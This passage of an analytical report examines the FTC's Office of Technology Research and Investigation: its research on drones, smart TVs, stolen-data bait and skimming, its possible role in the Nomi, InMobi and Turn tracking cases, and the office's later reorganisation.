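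The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank whose Daniel Castro had criticised claims about discrimination in 2014, thought the selection was one-sided. ITIF reported in *PrivacyCon FTC Packs Stage “Yes People”* (2016) that the FTC had received over 80 submissions and rejected most of those from industry, including work by researchers at GitHub, PayPal and Microsoft. The rejections alone do not prove bias, since the papers may have been weaker. The FTC's agenda also lists ITIF's Alan McQuinn on one of the panels, though he was there to comment on research rather than present it.

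A year later, in *Opening Remarks of FTC Chairwoman Edith Ramirez*, Ramirez (2017) gave the cross-device study as an example of PrivacyCon's value, saying "it was a tool presented at PrivacyCon that let us do it". This is doubtful because Brookman had presented findings two months before the first PrivacyCon, so OTech almost certainly had OpenWPM already. The example is better evidence for employing people who know which tools academics have built.

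### Drones and televisions

In autumn 2016 the FTC held three half-day events, on ransomware, drones and smart TVs, and OTech prepared research for each. For the ransomware event, it worked with New York University to study dozens of variants, according to *FTC Announces Agenda for Sept 7 Event on Ransomware* (2016).

For the drone event on 13 October, OTech and Chrysm Watson Ross, a visiting graduate student, tested three drones that cost under $200. All three created Wi-Fi networks that anyone could join without a password, and sent video and control signals unencrypted. Two let a user log in to the drone's onboard computer as an administrator, one of them without a password.

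Calandrino demonstrated the problem on stage, according to the FTC's (2016) transcript. He connected a laptop to a drone and watched its video feed. He then flew a drone from a phone while Watson Ross used the laptop to shut down the drone's control program, and the drone fell. The demonstration shows that a cheap product can have such flaws, but three drones are too few to show how common they are.

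In *An overview of Smart TVs*, Brookman and Klein reported on 7 December that all three sets they tested reserved broad rights to monitor viewing and had default settings that favoured data collection. Two regularly contacted their manufacturers' servers. One slide shows a set playing a DVD while communicating with a content-recognition server, which can identify what is on the screen.

When staff used the privacy controls, one of those two sets stopped all regular communication and the other nearly did. TV apps usually contacted fewer third parties than apps on the web or on phones, but staff found no controls over what the TV apps collected. Much of the traffic was encrypted, so staff could see where it went more easily than what it contained. The law firm WilmerHale's *Summary of the FTC’s 12/7 Workshop on Smart TV* noted that manufacturers could also have passed data on from their own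 servers.

### Bait for thieves

OTech ran its best-known experiment in spring 2017, after Ramirez left in February. Staff invented 100 consumers with realistic names, addresses and passwords, and gave each a credit card, a bitcoin wallet or an online payment account. They posted the data on a website where thieves look for stolen credentials, on 27 April and again on 4 May, according to WPTV's *Identity thieves used stolen data 9 minutes after it was posted online*.

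The Identity Theft Resource Center's *It Only Takes Minutes for a Thief to Use Your Data* reported that an hour and a half passed after the first posting before anyone tried to use the data. After the second, it took nine minutes. Thieves made over 1,200 attempts to get into the accounts and tried to buy things such as clothes, games and pizza. The FTC said two-factor authentication, which requires a code as well as a password, kept them out. The experiment covered one website that thieves were known to watch, so nine minutes is not a general estimate of how fast they use stolen data.

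Phoebe Rouge found much longer delays in a study she presented in November 2020. She identified 50 online shops that appeared to contain skimming code, which copies customers' card details at checkout. The FTC reported that thieves used 15 of the cards entered there during the next 11 months, and that the first fraudulent charge on each came between 16 and 240 days after the card was entered. This finding is useful to an agency that has to prove harm, because an early count of victims could be far too low.

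In August 2020, Min Hee Kim presented a study of what large online merchants do with the phone numbers customers provide for two-factor codes. Over two months, OTech saw no marketing messages to those numbers and no sign in the web traffic that the merchants had shared them. As in the cross-device study, staff could not have seen a transfer between two companies' servers.

### Few studies of algorithms

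FTC documents give a subject and a date for ten OTech studies from 2015 to 2021. Three were mainly about data practices: children's apps, cross-device tracking and phone numbers used for two-factor authentication. Two were about connected devices, the drones and the televisions. The other five were about security and fraud: ransomware, the planted data, web skimming, email authentication (2017) and websites that pay people for small tasks such as writing fake reviews (2021).

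None of the ten was mainly about algorithms, although OTech's mandate had included algorithmic transparency from the start. Samuel Levine, then director of the Bureau, wrote in the FTC's *Looking back* in 2023 that OTech had researched social media algorithms, but he gave no title, date or findings. The FTC also lists its January 2016 big data report among OTech's related reports, but the workshop that led to it took place before OTech existed. Connected cars, also in the mandate, were the subject of a workshop and a staff summary.

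One likely reason is that OTech's usual methods show what a device sends and receives, but not how a company uses the data in between. The work was still possible, though. The first PrivacyCon devoted a session to tools for detecting discrimination and targeting from outside a company, and Salsburg was on its discussion panel.

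## Did the technologists change what the FTC did, and did the arrangement last?

The FTC rarely says who worked on an investigation, so most of the evidence that technologists affected its cases is indirect. Three settlements from Ramirez's years, with Nomi, InMobi and Turn, involved companies that tracked people through their phones after telling them they could refuse. The cases differ in how much technical knowledge it took to show that the promise was false.

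### A promise anyone could check

Nomi's privacy policy pledged that people could always opt out of its tracking through its website "as well as at any retailer using Nomi's technology". The website did offer an opt-out, but in April 2015 the FTC alleged that the shops did not and that nobody told shoppers about the tracking. Nomi had collected information on about nine million devices in nine months.

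Nomi's sensors recorded each phone's MAC address, device type and signal strength, along with the time, and they picked up phones outside the shop as well. Nomi could then tell a shop how many people had walked past, how long others had stayed and how many had come back. Shops received only totals. The FTC pointed out in its complaint that Nomi's hashed addresses still identified individual phones, and Soltani explained this on the agency's blog a week later.

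But the case did not depend on the hashing, because anyone could have tested the promise by walking into a shop and asking to opt out. The FTC's announcement doesn't mention a technologist. The clearest sign of Soltani's influence came afterwards, when Julie Brill cited his post while describing shop tracking to an advertising audience (Brill, 2016, *AdExchanger Industry Preview 2016 Keynote Address*).

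The vote was 3-2, and the two dissenters' objections had little to do with technology. Maureen Ohlhausen thought the FTC should spend its limited resources on cases where consumers had been harmed. According to WilmerHale's *FTC Finalizes First Privacy Settlement Against a Retail Tracking Firm*, she objected to punishing a young company that had tried to do more than the law required and had erred "without benefitting itself". Joshua Wright expected the case to discourage companies from offering choices voluntarily.

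Jessica Rich gave the opposing view of deception in *Interview with Jessica Rich, Former Director, FTC Bureau of Consumer Protection* (Kestenbaum, 2017). She argued that a materially false statement injures both the consumers entitled to rely on it and honest competitors. That seems right as an account of deception, but it doesn't fully answer Wright, because Nomi would have been safer if it had promised nothing.

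### Location without permission

InMobi, an advertising network based in Singapore, supplied software that developers built into their apps to sell ads. The company said the software would track people's locations only if they opted in. In June 2016 the FTC alleged that InMobi had tracked hundreds of millions of people, including some who had refused.

Phones require apps to get permission before reading their location, but InMobi's software could still see which Wi-Fi network a phone was using. The company mapped the networks using location data from people who had given permission and records of which networks were near them. When someone else's phone connected to a mapped network, InMobi could infer where that person was. On Android, it could often also use networks the phone was in range of but not connected to.

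This account comes from *A deep dive into mobile app location privacy following the InMobi settlement* (Sannappa and Cranor, 2016). The security company Pindrop quoted them as writing that the tracking continued until December 2015, even on phones whose owners had turned off all location services.

In 2012 FTC staff tested children's apps by searching their traffic for the phone's location. That search would probably have missed InMobi's method, because a network's identifier doesn't look like a location. An investigator would have to know that a company can work out a location from the identifier. InMobi is therefore a better example than Nomi of a case that needed technical knowledge.

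It is less clear who supplied that knowledge. The FTC listed Nithan Sannappa as a staff contact for the case. Lorrie Cranor became chief technologist in January 2016, after the tracking had stopped. She could still have advised on the complaint or the settlement, but the post she wrote with Sannappa shows only that she explained the case afterwards.

The settlement set a $4 million penalty but reduced it to $950,000 because of InMobi's finances. The FTC could seek a penalty for a first offence because InMobi had also allegedly broken the children's privacy rules.

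### The cookie that came back

Turn helped advertisers target ads. It told people in its privacy policy that they could block targeted advertising by setting their browsers to block or limit cookies. But Verizon Wireless was adding a header to its customers' web traffic, a line of text containing a code that identified each customer. If a customer deleted Turn's cookie, Turn could use the code to put the same cookie back.

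This discovery came from Jonathan Mayer, the Stanford researcher who had exposed Google's tracking cookies, rather than from the FTC. He published it in Web Policy's *The Turn-Verizon Zombie Cookie* (2015). He wrote a program that visited popular websites and cleared its cookies after every page, and ran it once with a Verizon header and once without. He looked for long cookie values that recurred only on the run with the header, and found that Turn's had returned on over a hundred pages. A cookie came back even when the header contained made-up text.

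Mayer also tried Turn's opt-out, which recorded his choice in another cookie. When he cleared his browser, the tracking cookie came back and the opt-out cookie did not. According to AdExchanger's *Turning The Page?* (2016), Turn's then general counsel, Max Ochoa, replied that the company had kept opt-out choices on its own server and had not shown targeted ads to people who opted out. Mayer doubted this, but conceded that it could be verified only from Turn's server.

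OTech had the same difficulty in its study of cross-device tracking. But in an investigation, the FTC can demand the company's records, and a technologist can help the lawyers decide what to ask for.

Turn settled in December 2016 without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC alleged that blocking cookies had not stopped Turn's tracking and that its opt-out worked only in mobile browsers, although the company had said it covered apps too. Mayer's post does not include the allegation about apps, so the FTC did more than repeat his findings. The order required an effective opt-out but no payment. Verizon had already agreed to pay the Federal Communications Commission $1.35 million over the headers (Loeb & Loeb, 2016).

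Turn described a "nearly 2-year process", which suggests that the FTC's inquiry began in early 2015, soon after Mayer's post. On 6 February, senators also asked Ramirez to investigate what Verizon had told its customers, citing press reports about Turn, according to Next TV's *Senators Urge FCC, FTC Investigation Of Supercookies* (2015). The FTC did not announce OTech until March.

OTech probably contributed later. The FTC named Justin Brookman, OTech's policy director, as one of two staff contacts for the Turn settlement. Consumer Reports' *Justin Brookman*, a biography from his next employer, credits him with helping to "initiate and investigate" cases against data brokers and tracking companies. It does not name Turn, but together with the FTC's staff listing, it is the strongest public link between OTech and a particular case. Brookman had previously worked for New York's attorney general,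 so he may have worked on Turn more as an investigator than as a technical expert.

He had also come to the FTC from an advocacy group, where he coordinated a campaign for stronger privacy protections. A company under investigation could reasonably wonder whether he would treat it fairly. But the commissioners decide whether to bring a case, and they voted 3-0 for this one. The FTC (2017) reported a 2-0 vote to make the order final in April 2017. By then Ohlhausen, who had dissented in Nomi, was acting chair and one of two commissioners left. Her vote is better evidence that the case was sound than anything its investigators might say.

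### Confidential help

OTech's page on the FTC website lists the Turn case and several others under "related enforcement" without explaining how they are related. The page uses "related" just as loosely for the big data report, so the label does not prove that OTech worked on these cases.

People who ran the agency gave OTech more credit. Brill said in January 2016 that its researchers and technologists worked "hand-in-hand with our attorneys and economists". Samuel Levine, the Bureau's director in 2023, wrote for the FTC that OTech had made a "confidential contribution" to investigations and litigation, and had given the Bureau's attorneys the technical understanding they needed to build cases. In the interview with Kestenbaum, Rich listed InMobi, Turn and the television maker Vizio among her achievements, and mentioned just afterwards that the Bureau had created OTech to help with such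 investigations.

None of the three named a case that OTech had worked on, and Levine was writing to mark the transfer of OTech's roles to a new office, an occasion for praise. But the FTC keeps its investigations confidential, so even good technical advice would leave little public evidence. OTech probably helped with a fair number of cases, though there is no public example of one that would have failed without it.

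### Advice on biased data

The technologists' influence on policy is easier to trace, because policy reports cite their sources in footnotes. The FTC published *Big Data: A Tool for Inclusion or Exclusion?* in January 2016, sixteen months after the workshop where Sweeney and Jinyan Zang presented their study of online ads. In the report, the FTC asks companies to consider whether their data leaves out some groups, whether their model repeats past bias, how accurate its predictions are, and whether relying on them is fair.

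One of its examples is a hiring algorithm that considers only applicants from top colleges, which may carry over bias from college admissions. In another, an employer found that people who lived near work stayed in their jobs longer, but a different employer left distance out of its hiring algorithm because neighbourhoods differ in racial composition.

The report also explains how existing laws apply. A company that compiles data for decisions about credit, jobs or insurance may have to let people see the data and correct it. A lender can break the law by treating a protected group worse, or by using a neutral rule that disproportionately harms the group. The lender can defend such a rule by showing that it meets a legitimate business need that a less harmful rule would not. Section 5 bars a company from selling its analytics to a customer it knows, or has reason to know, will use them to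 defraud or discriminate.

One passage is directly relevant to the credit card ads that Sweeney and Zang had studied. Advertising a credit offer to one community is unlikely by itself to violate the credit discrimination law if anyone can apply. A case would generally also need evidence about who got the loans and on what terms. The Justice Department had sometimes used a lender's advertising choices as part of such evidence, so records of where ads appeared could still help an investigator.

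The footnotes cite Soltani on several risks, including that online shops might charge people different prices depending on their postal code. He made these remarks at an FTC seminar in March 2014, seven months before the agency announced his appointment. The report also cites Solon Barocas, a researcher who had spoken at the workshop, on how errors and bias can enter at every stage of an analysis. Much of the technical content therefore came from people the FTC had invited to speak rather than from research by its own staff.

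The report changed no rules. The law firm BakerHostetler told businesses that they could "take comfort" in the report's "non-expansive application of current law". The report's example of a case about scoring customers dated from 2008, two years before the FTC had a chief technologist. In that case, a credit card company settled FTC allegations that it had failed to disclose that it treated payments for marriage counselling, therapy or tyre repairs as signs of risk.

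OTech's cross-device study had a quicker effect, at least on what a commissioner said. A year before the study came out, Brill used its early findings to argue to the advertising industry that people needed more control.

### About a dozen technologists

In 2012 Peter Maass counted three technologists in the whole Bureau of Consumer Protection. According to Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy* (2023), the FTC planned to roughly double its technologists by hiring about 12, which implies that the whole agency had about a dozen. These counts cover different groups, but they suggest that the technical staff grew slowly over a decade in which the subject became much larger.

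Tejas Narechania, a faculty director at the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology, told the magazine that people had sometimes criticised the FTC for "not really fully understanding the technology" in the industries it oversees. He thought staff technologists would let it rely less on information from the companies it was investigating. An agency should be able to independently check explanations like Turn's claim about what its server had stored.

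Other regulators were also hiring technologists. Stephanie Nguyen, then the FTC's chief technology officer, listed some in a 2023 post for the agency, including the US Securities and Exchange Commission and authorities in Britain, France, Japan and the Netherlands. Britain's competition regulator already had a data unit in 2019. Nguyen's post shows that the FTC was following a common practice, but it gives no staff numbers to compare with the FTC's dozen.

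The FTC had few technologists for an agency that covers most of the economy, but it was short of other resources too. Rich said of the Bureau's cases against false health claims that for every one it brought, "there were hundreds we couldn't bring due to resources". More technologists would have found more violations, but the FTC would have had the same lawyers to pursue them.

Technologists can also learn more inside an investigation than outside one. Two years after OTech's reassuring study of merchants and security phone numbers, Twitter had to pay $150 million for letting advertisers target people with phone numbers and email addresses it had collected for security. The results don't conflict, because Twitter is not a merchant. But a company can match its users to an advertiser's list on its own servers, where a test like OTech's can't detect it.

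### After Ramirez

Ohlhausen kept the chief technologist post when she became acting chair in 2017, but chose a different kind of candidate, Neil Chilson, a lawyer with a master's degree in computer science who already worked in her office. According to Benton's *Acting FTC Chairman Ohlhausen Appoints Neil Chilson as Acting Chief Technologist*, his duties included managing the FTC's effort to understand "informational harms". The chief technologist's work depends heavily on what the chair wants to know, and this duty fits Ohlhausen's dissent in Nomi, where she had wanted the agency to concentrate on harm.

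The arrangement also depends on whether the chair appoints a chief technologist. In January 2020, under Joseph Simons, the FTC's *Organization Chart* showed the post as vacant. OTech continued to operate, and that month it helped run a workshop on voice cloning, the use of AI to imitate a particular person's voice.

OTech's best-documented effect on policy also dates from this period. In July 2019 it and another part of the Bureau held a workshop on how manufacturers make products hard to repair, such as by gluing in parts or limiting the supply of spares. The FTC used research and comments gathered for the workshop in a report to Congress, which found "scant evidence" for the manufacturers' justifications. Levine later called OTech "instrumental" in developing the agency's right-to-repair strategy.

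FedScoop's *Federal Trade Commission launches an Office of Technology* reports that the FTC created the office in February 2023 under Nguyen, who had been acting chief technology officer for a year before her formal appointment in October 2022. The FTC said the office would help develop investigative techniques, review the data and documents companies hand over, and design remedies. The commissioners approved it 4-0, with support from both parties. Christine Wilson, the only remaining Republican, voted for it even though she had just announced that she would resign over the agency's use of its powers.

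The new office took over OTech's roles and served the whole agency, whereas OTech had belonged to the consumer bureau. The wider scope made sense because the same advertising system can raise questions about both privacy and competition. But a shared office has to divide its people among competing requests, so lawyers may have to plan an investigation without a technologist. Nguyen said her team would keep working with the technologists in the bureaus, which would reduce this problem if enough of them stayed there.

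Centralising the adviser's job and the research staff in one office also leaves them more exposed if a chair loses interest or the budget shrinks. When the FTC had no chief technologist in 2020, OTech's research continued because OTech had its own managers and a place in the Bureau.

The FTC has been cutting staff since 2025, and in 2026 its chief technology officer is again serving in an acting role, as Chilson did in 2017 and Nguyen did in her first year. It is unclear how many of the technologists who joined in 2023 remain.
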